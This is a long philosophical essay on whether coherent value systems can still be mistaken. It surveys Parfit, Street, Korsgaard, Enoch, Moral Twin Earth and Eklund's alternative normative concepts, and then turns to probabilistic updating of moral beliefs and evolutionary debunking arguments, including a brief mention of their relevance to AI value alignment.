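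James Dreier tried to defend the moderate position in 1996. If Maurice's new ranking is transitive, he must prefer staying at home without being a coward to mountaineering. He could never face this choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine it, and if he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are circular. So transitivity does rule out some preferences, but only if we count preferences about impossible choices.

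Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that people who seem reasonable can fail the test. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests that she would prefer staying at home to mountaineering in the choice Dreier imagines. Dreier could reply that in her case we should divide up the trip to Rome instead. But that reply doesn't answer Filipović's objection that Herb can pass the test too. Herb only has to prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, and given how he feels, he may well do so.

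Mamou thinks that decision theory starts from a description containing everything the person cares about, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are good. Filipović replies that Herb cares very much about whether Volkswagen is on offer. Filipović would rather give up dividing outcomes finely and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others, though someone would then have to decide which areas those are.

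Each of these proposals either lets Herb pass or relies on a judgment about what it is reasonable to care about. H and S disagree about such judgments, since only S counts the pain of fish. An S villager could adopt a rule under which pain always justifies a preference, and H would then fail the test. But an H villager would have no reason to accept that rule and could reject it without contradicting himself.

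### The scratched finger

If coherence is the only test, some very strange values pass it. In a passage of the *Treatise* that Mamou quotes, Hume says it isn't contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of ...". He thought a preference could be unreasonable only if it came with a false judgment, and that even then the fault was in the judgment.

This example is coherent only if the man objects to the scratching itself, and more than to anything else. If he just wanted to keep his finger healthy, he would be making a mistake, because the end of the world would harm it more than a scratch. A rule that ranks worlds first by how few scratches one man's finger gets, and only then by anything else, is very odd but contains no contradiction.

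Hume also says that a person can prefer what he acknowledges to be his own lesser good to his greater without going against reason. In this case the person's preference is strange, but his value system may be ordinary, since he agrees with everyone else about which good is greater. To have a strange value system, he would have to think that a scratch on his finger really was worse than the end of the world.

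### Pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that some coherent preferences are irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs that would explain this. He knows the pain on Tuesday will be worse, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar.

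Parfit argues that the man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. He prefers the agony only because it will come on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it.

Parfit objects that the man ignores a reason he has, which is that agony hurts more than mild pain whatever day it is. Parfit doesn't claim that the man's preferences contradict each other, so if he is right, some coherent value systems are unreasonable. But his premise about what counts as a reason is itself a normative claim. Someone who thinks that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter will reject it, just as an H villager rejects the claim that fish pain matters in itself.

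Parfit's man is inconsistent over time, because on Tuesday he minds the pain as much as anyone would. On Monday he would pay to replace a mild operation on Wednesday with an agonising one on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to change it back. Sharon Street discusses this version in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009), she points out that the man is at war with himself, since on other days he plots to make himself suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot.

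Street then describes Indy, a man whose preferences never change and who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays, even while he is feeling it. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached once a week, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. He schedules his operations for Tuesdays because they won't bother him then. Once we imagine his life in detail, it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake.

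Chappell objects that Indy cares about how pain feels to him, which is normal, and not about whether it falls on a Tuesday. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he no longer minded his pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, Chappell has him choose between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday so that his usual detachment didn't help. The Wednesday session would make him suffer only moderately. Choosing Wednesday would show that he isn't indifferent, but if he chose Tuesday, Chappell thinks, he would be as irrational as Parfit's man.

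Chappell is right that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind, so Street's story doesn't show that the preference of Parfit's man is reasonable. The story does show that our first reaction to such a case may depend on details we have filled in without noticing. But Chappell's verdict on the man who chooses Tuesday rests on intuition, as he says himself. The man knows what both sessions will be like and his preferences fit together, so the critic still has no contradiction to point to.

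### Caligula

Most people find it easier to call the Tuesday man irrational than to care much that he is, because he harms only himself. In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) gives a nastier example, an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs and plans carefully. He doesn't secretly long for friendship, and no amount of reflection would make him regret what he does.

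Street calls people like Caligula and the Tuesday man *ideally coherent eccentrics*. They challenge her own view that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's values together with the facts. If Caligula is as coherent as Gibbard supposes, her view implies that he has most reason to torture people. Realists often take this as proof that her view is false.

Street accepts the conclusion but tries to make it less shocking. We tend to picture Caligula as a human being, and nearly every human being also wants things that conflict with torturing people, such as affection, trust or a good opinion of himself. His own values may well give such a person reason to stop. Someone with no such values at all would be a creature very unlike us. Street's view also doesn't require anyone to put up with Caligula, because other people have every reason to stop him even if he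 has every reason to torture people.

Parfit and Street still disagree about whether the agony of Caligula's victims gives him a reason to stop. Parfit thinks it does, whatever Caligula wants, while Street thinks it does only if something he values is at stake. Her reply makes it easier to believe that he isn't confused, but realists never had to say he was, because they can hold that a perfectly clear-headed person may be wrong about what matters. They can therefore agree with Street that Caligula is coherent, which is all that openness requires. This doesn't settle whether ordinary people would keep such values if they knew more.

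Caligula's *desires* might be coherent even if he has no moral views. He has a rival value system only if he thinks that other people's suffering is good and that he ought to cause it. Foot would have doubted that he could be using "good" in its ordinary sense. But the rule he follows is easy to state, and we know exactly what it would recommend.

### Values from agency

Some followers of Kant think Caligula is less coherent than he looks. They argue that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to certain values, whatever else they want. Korsgaard (1992) gives the best-known argument of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity*.

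1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a mother, a fisherman or a citizen. Korsgaard calls these *practical identities*.
3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but without any identity at all she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. She needs such identities because she is a reflective human being, so if she treats any of her reasons as binding, she must also value her own humanity.
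5. Reasons are by nature public, so she must value the humanity of others too.

Caligula's best reply is to reject the last step, since he may value his own power to choose without caring about anybody else's. Korsgaard answers that reasons can't be private in this way. She compares them to words, drawing on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only he could understand. But a reason can be public, in the sense that other people can understand it, without giving them a reason to do anything. Caligula understands very well why his victims want him to stop, and that understanding makes him better at torturing them.

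David Enoch has an objection that applies even if every step succeeds. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), he criticises *constitutivism*, the family of views that try to derive reasons from what something must have to be an action or an agent at all. Constitutivists compare action with building a house. If a builder asks why his house should keep out the rain, we can tell him that he isn't building a house unless he is trying to make a shelter. Similarly, constitutivists hope to tell a sceptic that he isn't acting at all unless he respects certain norms.

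Enoch's sceptic replies that she is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is as similar to an agent as possible but lacks whatever is constitutive of agency. She doesn't care that she isn't an agent, just as someone who moves chess pieces around because they look pretty doesn't care that he isn't playing chess. If she had some independent reason to be an agent, we could appeal to it, but that reason would not come from the nature of agency, so constitutivism would no longer explain where all reasons come from.

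Constitutivists have replied that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. Nobody can decide to leave it, because deciding is something agents do. Enoch responds to them in a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (Brady 2011), where he argues that being engaged in an activity, even inescapably, isn't enough to give a person a reason to pursue its aim. For example, a game called chess* could be like chess except that you win only if you checkmate your opponent in an even number of moves. Anyone in the early stages of a game of chess is also playing chess*, but she has no reason to try to win at chess*.

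David Velleman, another constitutivist, replies instead that agents necessarily want to understand what they are doing, so a sceptic who asks why she should care about understanding herself already does care. Enoch finds this implausible, because he could let his daughter win at chess and still be playing chess without caring about winning. He also thinks the reply misses the point, since the sceptic asked whether she *should* care, and Velleman tells her only that she does.

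Other philosophers think the sceptic's question is less damaging than it looks. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that we can sensibly ask about our reasons only as agents, so agency's own norm leaves no question about reasons unanswered. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2018), the nature of agency could give agents real reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

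Paakkunainen's point seems right. Parents can have reasons to look after their children even if they had no reason to become parents, so Enoch's question doesn't refute constitutivism on its own. But the example works because we already think that a child's needs matter. A constitutivist still has to explain why the aims built into agency are like a child's needs and not like the rules of chess.

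The replies also don't show how many value systems constitutivism would exclude. Enoch notes that constitutivists can derive more norms by building more into agency, but this makes it less plausible that every agent must have what they build in. Velleman's aim of self-understanding is fairly modest, and Caligula may understand himself perfectly. Korsgaard's conclusion would exclude Caligula's values but not H or S, since neither treats human beings as worthless. She thinks people have obligations to animals too, but she needs further argument to show it.

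Showing that every agent must value something also doesn't show that it is valuable. Nobody could correctly believe that there are no believers, but there might have been none. In the same way, it might be impossible to act without valuing humanity even if humanity had no value. A constitutivist can reply that to be valuable just *is* to be something every agent must value. But that would be a substantial theory of value, and a perfectly coherent agent could reject it.

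## Whether there could be different concepts of "good" and "ought"

So far the H and S villagers have meant the same thing by "wrong" and disagreed about which acts are wrong. People might also differ in what they mean. *Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2012) gives the example of a Briton who points at a plate and truly says "that is chips" while an American truly says that it isn't. If two communities' words for "ought" differed in this way, each community could know everything about what it called "ought", and they would still act differently. The space of values could then be larger than the space of facts in a second way, because a question would remain open even for a person who knew all the facts and also knew what she ought to do.

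Different verdicts alone don't show that two cultures have different moral concepts. R. M. Hare described one culture that thinks it wrong not to fight for one's country and another that thinks it wrong to fight. Eklund points out that they may share a concept but disagree about what falls under it, like two people who disagree about which mushrooms are poisonous. To tell whether they share a concept, we need to know how a word like "wrong" gets its *reference*, the property it picks out.

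### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Our word "water" refers to H2O, and the same word on Twin Earth refers to XYZ. On each planet, the word refers to the stuff its speakers have been dealing with, even if they know no chemistry.

Richard Boyd, one of the philosophers known as Cornell realists, proposed in 1988 that "good" works in the same way. On his theory, a word refers to a property if the causal links between them tend, over time, to make what people say using the word approximately true of the property. If human well-being has shaped the use of "good" in this way, then "good" refers to human well-being, no matter how people define the word.

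Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles for new wave moral semantics*, argued against this theory with a thought experiment about a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth the property behind our use of "right" is the one a consequentialist theory describes, so that right acts are those with the best results. On Moral Twin Earth, the property behind the use of "right" is instead the one a deontological theory describes. The people there are otherwise much like us. They tend to do what they call "right" and treat it as especially important when they decide how to act.

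Suppose we say that it is right to kill one person to save five, and our twins say that it isn't. Boyd's theory implies that we are both correct and have nothing to disagree about, because our word "right" and theirs refer to different properties. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) notes that when we say "water is H2O" and our twins say "water is not H2O", nobody has the impression of a real disagreement. But with "right" there does seem to be one. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell the story with Martians. They think that if humans and Martians learnt each other's languages and began to live and trade together, the two sides would obviously translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

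They conclude that "right" doesn't get its reference in the way "water" does. They also think the problem could arise without Martians. For example, Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether governments may spend money on welfare, and each had thought carefully about his position. If different properties lie behind their uses of "impermissible", Boyd's theory implies that they were talking past each other.

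Boyd had considered a similar case. In the sixteenth century many people believed in the divine right of kings, and the well-being of kings and aristocrats might seem to have governed how they used the word "right". Boyd replied that, at bottom, the well-being of people in general governed it even then. Eklund thinks this may be a reasonable guess about history, but that it doesn't show that no community could be different. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never open to the objection, because it also contains an epistemic condition on reference. David Merli objects that Horgan and Timmons never explain how the twins' words came to refer to something else, and suggests that our reactions might change if they did.

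Two communities can conflict even if neither has said anything false, as when one is about to kill a person the other wants to save. Our impression that we disagree with the twins might come from this kind of conflict over what to do. Moral Twin Earth is therefore good evidence that "right" differs from "water", but weaker evidence that the twins' word must refer to the same property as ours.

### Eklund's further question

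Eklund asks what would follow if the words did refer to different properties. Suppose that people on an island across the bay from the village have a word "ought" that plays the same part in their decisions as ours does in ours, but is true of different acts. We can write their word as "ought\*". Suppose also that S is the truth about what people ought to do, and that people ought\* to do whatever serves human interests best. In the case where fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat, S implies that everyone ought to stay ashore. But fishing is still the best-paid work, so everyone ought\* to fish. Unlike the rival principles of moral contingentism, these two truths hold in the same world.

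If a villager tells an islander that he ought to stop fishing, the islander can agree but add that he ought\* to carry on, and the villager has to admit that this is also true. In Eklund's own, more disturbing example, the other community is about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good, and everything its members say in reply to our protests is true. We may still feel that they have missed something. Eklund's 2017 book on the problem, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, describes a character called Bad Guy, who can answer every criticism we make of him with an equally true criticism of us in his own terms.

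Eklund calls what seems to be left over the *further question*. It is surprisingly hard to state.

| Attempt to state it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| What ought people to do? | The answer is "stay ashore", but only because the question contains "ought". |
| What ought\* people to do? | The answer is "fish", for the same reason. |
| Which concept ought people to follow? | Presumably "ought", but people ought\* to follow "ought\*". |
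| Which property does our word "ought" refer to? | This is a question about our language, and the islander needn't care about the answer. |

If there is a further question that nobody can put into words, a person could know every truth about what she ought to do and still worry that she was following the wrong concept. If there isn't one, the villager follows "ought", the islander follows "ought\*", and no question remains about which concept to follow. Eklund thinks it would then be complacent to keep treating what we ought to do as objectively more important than what we ought\* to do. It would be more reasonable to conclude that such questions matter less than we thought.

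The problem doesn't affect every realist. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) distinguishes ordinary ("mere") moral realists from *ardent* realists, who also hold that reality itself somehow favours some acts over others. A mere realist can accept that there are truths about "ought" and truths about "ought\*". An ardent realist has to say that one of the concepts is privileged, and Eklund doubts that she can explain what this means. If "privileged" is a normative word, the islanders can say that their concept is privileged\*. If it is a descriptive word, they can grant that our concept has the feature it describes and ask why that should change what they do.

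How much this matters depends on how far the concepts diverge. If every possible "ought" ruled out torture and they differed only over white lies, we could rely on the verdicts they shared. Eklund replies that someone who relies on them has stopped treating our own "ought" as the one that counts, and cares instead about what any word with the role of "ought" must apply to.

### The comparison with geometry

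Clarke-Doane arrives at a similar problem from mathematics, using his example of two lines that must meet in Euclidean geometry but need not in hyperbolic geometry. He defines *pluralism* about a subject as the view that there are many concepts like the ones we use in it, all of them equally true of something, independently of human minds and languages. Almost everyone is a pluralist about pure geometry, including people who believe mathematical objects really exist.

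He extends the view to set theory, where mathematicians can accept or reject principles such as the Axiom of Choice without contradiction. If only one system of principles were true, it would be hard to explain how we knew which, since we could easily have believed others. A pluralist can explain this knowledge, because people who had accepted other principles would have been right about other sets.

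Clarke-Doane thinks pluralism about morality may be even easier to defend, because it needs only properties, and on most views properties are plentiful. For example, each of the 81 hyperplans for the village gives a possible meaning for "permitted", namely "permitted by this hyperplan". Each meaning is true of some acts, because a hyperplan always permits something. Anyone who knows which of the four cases is actual can work out all 81 lists of permitted acts.

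An ardent realist will say that most of these 81 are just rules, with no more authority than a club's rule about sneakers. This is a fair objection to counting them all as normative concepts, but it is less convincing against "ought\*", because the islanders build their lives around it and have their own word for authority too.

Clarke-Doane's main argument depends on a point where the comparison with geometry fails. Once a geometer has said which lines she means, she has nothing left to settle, but a villager who has said which "ought" she means still has to decide whether to launch the boat. Clarke-Doane concludes that knowing all the facts, including the normative ones, doesn't settle what to do.

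He supports this with the rule of logic that any conclusion following from one premise still follows when we add another. If the villager's knowledge that she ought to stay ashore settled whether to fish, it would still do so after she learnt that she ought\* to fish. But once she knows both, she can wonder which to follow, so knowing that she ought to stay ashore can't have settled the question on its own.

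This argument is not conclusive. Clarke-Doane admits that the rule doesn't strictly apply, because a decision isn't a proposition. In ordinary reasoning, new information can also reopen a question that earlier information had settled. For example, a witness's statement might settle who broke a window until we learn that the witness was abroad that day.

According to Clarke-Doane, the question of *what to do* remains, and a person answers it by deciding, not by believing something. He borrows this idea from Gibbard. He also argues that we can't invent a rival question of "what to do\*" in the same way, because we can only do one thing, even if there are many true accounts of what we ought to do. For this reason he calls practical questions objective, though no fact settles them.

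"Objective" seems too strong a word for this. The villager can't both launch her boat and leave it on the beach, so she can't accept both answers as a geometer can. But she may leave hers on the beach while an islander launches his, and on Clarke-Doane's view no fact makes either of them mistaken. Most people who call morality objective mean to rule that out.

### Reference fixed by role

If Ralph Wedgwood's theory is right, the problem doesn't arise. He starts with a very thin concept, roughly one act being better for me to choose than another, all things considered. Its basic rule is that anyone who accepts "x is better than y for me now" is committed to preferring x to y. He thinks the concept refers to whatever relation holds between two acts exactly when it is correct to prefer the first and a mistake to prefer the second. A preference is correct if it fits the goal of practical reasoning,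 supposing there is one.

Since the role alone fixes the reference, any word with that role refers to the same relation. If the islanders' word commits them to preferences in the same way as ours, then it doesn't express a separate "ought\*". When they call for fishing and we call for staying ashore, at least one side is wrong. This is what Horgan and Timmons thought we should say about Moral Twin Earth. Eklund notes that the theory doesn't have to describe any word we now use. As long as such a thin concept is possible, we could adopt it and use it to ask which of the thicker concepts to follow.

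But the theory depends heavily on the word "correct". An islander might say that preferences ought to be correct\*, meaning that they should fit the goal of practical reasoning\*. Wedgwood can answer that islanders and villagers both engage in the same activity, practical reasoning. That works only if the activity has the same goal for everyone. Korsgaard and Velleman tried to find something like this in the nature of agency, with limited success. If there is no such goal, the thin concept refers to nothing.

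Eklund adds that some communities might guide their lives by concepts with no close counterpart among ours. For example, a people might never ask what anyone ought to do, and instead do whatever would make the best story for their grandchildren. The concept that guides them has a different role from our "ought", so Wedgwood's theory allows it to refer to something different. We could then wonder again whether to live by our concepts or theirs.

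Wedgwood gives the best explanation of how we could really disagree with the islanders, but his explanation depends on a single goal that nobody has yet identified. Even if he is right, there would still be conceptual openness, because the villagers and islanders would share a concept and still have to find out whether H, S or something else was true of it.

### Reference magnets

Another proposal is that some properties attract reference. People who talked about gold before modern chemistry sometimes applied the word to fool's gold. We take them to have meant the element, rather than "gold or anything that looks like it", because the element is a much more unified kind. David Lewis called such properties more *natural*, and philosophers who apply the idea to language call them *reference magnets*.

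In 2006 Mark van Roojen used this idea to answer Moral Twin Earth. If one moral property is far more natural than its rivals, our word "right" and the twins' word could both refer to it, even though the two groups apply them to different acts. At least one group would be making mistakes, like people who mistook fool's gold for gold. This would explain why the reference of "right" seems to vary less between communities than the reference of "red", which depends much more on how people happen to sort colours.

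It is hard to say which property is the magnet. Neither *causing suffering* nor *serving human interests* is close to fundamental physics, and neither is obviously more natural than the other. Defenders can say that naturalness isn't a matter of physics alone, but then they need a way to measure it that doesn't assume the moral answer. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stable reference of "wrong" without appealing to naturalness. He uses a theory of interpretation on which the correct reading of people's thoughts is, roughly, the one that makes them most reasonable. His explanation also relies on assumptions about what is in fact reasonable, which the islanders might not share.

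Even if one of these explanations succeeds and everyone's "ought" refers to the same property, this would settle little. Eklund gives the example of two communities that apply the word "tasty" to different foods. In one of them, people happen to like exactly those foods that contain a certain chemical, so their word refers to a more natural property. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. In the same way, the islander could admit that our "ought" refers to a more natural property and still see no reason to stay ashore.

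Clarke-Doane (2026) generalizes the point in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. A linguist who knew everything about reference could tell the villager what her word "ought" picks out, but she wouldn't learn from that whether to fish. So reference magnets may explain how two communities could disagree, which is what Horgan and Timmons asked, but they don't answer Eklund or Clarke-Doane.

### Whether the question is confused

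The simplest reply is that there is no further question. Once a villager has concluded that she ought, all things considered, to stay ashore, she has finished deliberating, and learning about "ought\*" gives her nothing more to consider. If she still asks "But shall I?", either she is weak-willed or she hadn't reached that conclusion.

Clarke-Doane asks the people who say this what they mean by "finished" or "settled". If it is a fact that knowing what we ought to do settles what to do, then there is also a relation of settling\*, by which knowing what we ought\* to do settles\* what to do, and we can ask whether to go by settling or settling\*. If the speaker is instead expressing a commitment, then a commitment closes the question, as Clarke-Doane already held.

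The first half of this dilemma seems to prove too much, because we could make the same argument against a proof in arithmetic. The proof's premises support its conclusion, but we could invent a relation, support\*, that links the same premises to the opposite conclusion, and then ask whether to believe what the premises support or what they support\*. Hardly anyone would infer that proofs leave open what to believe. A realist can reasonably say that an invented relation doesn't by itself raise doubt about proofs or about fishing. But she can't dismiss the islanders so easily, because they have lived by "ought\*" all their lives and didn't invent it to challenge her.

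Camil Golub suggests settling the matter by ordinary moral argument. If the islanders' concept competes with ours, we can argue that our claims are true and theirs false. Eklund asks why their claims would be false. If "ought\*" refers to a different property, their claims about it may be true, and no argument about what people *ought* to do will show otherwise. Golub's suggestion works only if something else already ensures that the two words refer to the same property.

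Eklund says that the further question may be an illusion. Lau makes this easier to accept by separating the theoretical question of which concepts have a special privilege from the practical question of which to choose. The villager might find no sense in the theoretical question and still have to answer the practical one. Eklund thinks that giving up the theoretical question would make "ought" less important, but this doesn't clearly follow. A mother knows that other parents have as much reason to favour their children as she has to favour hers, and she doesn't love hers any less. The villager would lose the belief that reality favours her concepts. An ardent realist would consider that a serious loss, but the villager could still care about fish as much as before.

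Expressivists dissolve the question differently. On Gibbard's view, to judge that one ought to stay ashore is already to decide in favour of staying, so the villager can't make the judgment and leave the decision open. The choice between "ought" and "ought\*" is then a choice between hyperplans, which his pairs of worlds and hyperplans already represent. Eklund argues that this gives an expressivist no better claim than a realist to say that reality supports her choice, though many expressivists never wanted to say that. A realist who lets the reference of "ought" vary between communities needs a third component, besides the facts and the value system, to record which community's "ought" a person has decided to follow.

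## What learning a fact does to a set of values

When the villagers learn something about fish, their verdict on fishing may change while their basic values stay the same. We can use probabilities to see how far this holds. Suppose everyone in the village means the same thing by "wrong", but Ann is unsure whether H or S is correct. She gives H a probability of 0.6 and S 0.4. She gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that fish feel pain, and the same probability to the claim that there is plenty else to eat. She treats the three questions as *independent*, so learning the answer to one wouldn't change her confidence about the others.

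### The village in numbers

Ann gives each of the four pairs with S a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and each of the four with H a probability of 0.15. Fishing is wrong in only one pair, where fish feel pain, there is plenty else to eat and S is correct, so she gives "fishing is wrong" a probability of 0.1. When she learns that fish feel pain, she crosses out the four pairs where they don't and doubles the probabilities of the other four, so that the total is 1 again. "Fishing is wrong" rises to 0.2. When she learns that there is plenty else to eat, it doubles again to 0.4.

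| Claim | At first | After learning that fish feel pain | After also learning that nobody would go hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing is wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.4** |
| It would be wrong to fish in any case where fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

More facts about nerves or nets can't raise the first row above 0.4, because Ann's remaining doubt is about basic values. But if she had learnt that fish feel nothing, "fishing is wrong" would have fallen to 0.

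The first row is a derived value and the second is a basic one. A single fact can greatly raise or lower the probability of a derived value, but it can't make that value more probable than the basic values that support it, taken together. Learning the same facts can also make people disagree more. If Ann's neighbour Ben gives S a probability of 0.9 and otherwise agrees with her, his probability for the derived value rises from 0.225 to 0.9, and the gap between them grows from 0.125 to 0.5.

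*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) proves the general result behind the second row. Its possible worlds are pairs of a factual state and an evaluative state, much like Gibbard's. If the probability of every pair is the product of the probabilities of its two states, learning a purely factual claim never changes the probability of a purely evaluative one. Bradley and List add that the pairs make sense even if the facts fix the values, since a person may not know which moral theory is correct.

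Much of what people tell one another mixes fact and value. Suppose that, before Ann learns anything about fish or food, a teacher she trusts completely tells her that fishing isn't wrong. This rules out only the pair where it is wrong, which had a probability of 0.1, so her probability for S falls from 0.4 to 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. The facts now affect her basic values, because the teacher's remark has linked questions she had treated as independent. If she learns that fish feel pain, her probability for S falls to 0.25. If she then learns that nobody would go hungry, it falls to 0, because given both facts S would make fishing wrong.

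### A fact about why people hold H

A plain fact can also change the probability of a basic value if Ann already thinks the two are linked. Suppose a historian asks why so many villagers hold H and finds that the owner of the first fishing fleet paid the preacher to teach it. Ann thinks such a finding had a probability of 0.6 if S is correct and 0.3 if H is. She multiplies her prior probability for each value by the probability of the finding given that value, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for S and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for H. The probability of S rises from 0.4 to 0.24/0.42, or about 0.57. If she already knows about the fish and the food, the probability that fishing is wrong also rises from 0.4 to about 0.57.

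If the historian had found nothing of the kind, she would have had to lower S to 0.16 out of 0.58, or about 0.28. It would be cheating to count the finding in favour of S but ignore a failed search.

The figures 0.6 and 0.3 aren't in the historian's archive, so Ann needs some other reason for using them. Suppose she gave S a probability of 0.57 before she considered other people's opinions. She then noticed that nearly everybody held H. She thought this was twice as likely if H was correct as if S was, so she lowered the probability of S to 0.4. If the preacher would have taught H successfully whichever system was correct, then H's popularity was no evidence for H, and she should return the probability of S to 0.57.

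On this account, the discovery only takes away a reason for believing H. If Ann had never given weight to her neighbours' opinions, the discovery would not change S. The account also assumes that, without the preacher, people's moral opinions would tend to be right. If correct values have no influence on what people believe, the popularity of H was never evidence for it.

### Evolution and the origins of values

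Evolution may have done to everybody what the fleet owner did to the village. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* use the origins of our values to challenge our reasons for holding them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide such an argument into a causal claim, that natural selection shaped some or all of our values, and an epistemic claim, that natural selection doesn't track the truth about value. They compare learning this about our values to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it.

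The causal claim is fairly plausible. Street (2006) points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that creatures that took danger as a reason to go ahead would have run off cliffs and left few descendants. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. Hardly anyone thinks we should punish people for being altruistic, though that is a possible value. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others that have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than full moral judgments, and that reflection and language came later. She describes her evolutionary claims as speculation and her argument as conditional on them.

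She then presents realists with a dilemma. If selection had no connection with truths about value that hold whatever we think, most of our values are probably wrong. If realists say there was a connection because selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, they are making a scientific claim that she thinks fails. It seems enough to say that certain tendencies helped our ancestors survive and have children, whether or not the resulting judgments were true. Street gives up realism rather than her values. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) replies that the main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts are flawed.

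Ann can't use Street's argument to choose between H and S, because natural selection presumably influenced the concern for suffering behind S as well as the partiality behind H. If that history is equally likely on either system, the probability of S stays at 0.4. She would need an argument that discredits one system more than the other. Dale and Saad list several such arguments. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial benevolence, and François Jaquet argues that people favour their own species because of tribal tendencies. Jaquet's argument would count against H, but also against part of S, since S puts human hunger ahead of fish pain. A third system that gave the hunger and the pain equal weight might gain the most.

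### Whether the link needs a normative premise

Someone who holds H can object that this argument assumes what it is supposed to support. If only human interests matter, then our tribal tendencies happened to lead us to the truth. A critic who says they led us astray seems to need the normative premise that species doesn't matter in itself. In the baobab pill case, a botanist can tell us where the trees grow, but nobody can check our values against the truth without relying on some of those values.

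Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, makes a similar point against Street. He argues that realists can accept one side of her dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had. In the village example, if suffering really is bad, natural selection helped people start to find this out by making animals hate their own pain. If suffering isn't bad, natural selection led them towards a false belief. Ann can't tell which of these happened until she knows whether suffering is bad, which is part of what she wanted to learn from the history.

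But some debunking arguments require much less than this. The case of the preacher relied on the premise that if people would have believed something whether or not it was true, their believing it is no evidence that it is true. Someone who holds H can accept this premise about evidence without giving up any view about fish. The premise is still normative, because it concerns what people ought to believe. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common response to Street is that her argument would refute realism about reasons for belief as well as about reasons for action.

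An argument that debunks *all* normative judgments therefore threatens its own premise. Dale and Saad raise a related problem for anyone who tries to correct discredited values with a better standard, such as "follow whichever moral theory is true". The judgment that we should use this standard is among those the argument discredits. They also note that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to accept it and abandon most of what we believe. Narrower arguments can avoid both problems if everyone involved can accept the premises that remain.

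For some antirealists, the link comes from the nature of moral truth. Dale and Saad describe a view on which moral truths are whatever people would settle on if they reflected properly with full information. Suppose that learning how their attitude toward wasting food evolved would lead people reflecting this way to drop the claim that it is always wrong. On this view, evidence about how the attitude evolved would then count against the claim. But a person must first accept this theory of moral truth, which no fact about evolution entails.

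Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with artificial intelligence. If developers give a system a set of values without exposing it to debunking arguments, it may change its values when it encounters such arguments later. They think training a highly capable system to ignore all debunking arguments probably wouldn't work, and that a system trained to accept all of them would soon have values nobody intended. Developers would have to teach it to tell good debunking arguments from bad ones, and philosophers still disagree about how to do that.

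### Lewis's argument about desire and belief

When we give Ann a probability that fishing is wrong, we treat that judgment as a belief. If it is one, we might expect her desire for the boats to stay ashore to grow as she becomes surer that staying ashore would be good. David Lewis argued in 1988, and again more simply in 1996, that desire can't match belief in this way.

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, a reprint of the first paper) begins with your university department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy, and you reluctantly vote for him. Opponents of Hume say that your belief about what would be good moved you to act against your desires. Lewis answers that you also had a desire to hire the best candidate, although it was a "cold" one that gave you no pleasure.

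He argues formally against the *desire-as-belief* thesis, which states that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes that it would be good. If we measure both from 0 to 1, V(A) = P(A is good), where V(A) is how much she wants A to be true and P is her probability. He adds a second principle, *invariance*, which states that learning that A is true doesn't change V(A). It follows that learning A doesn't change her probability that A is good.

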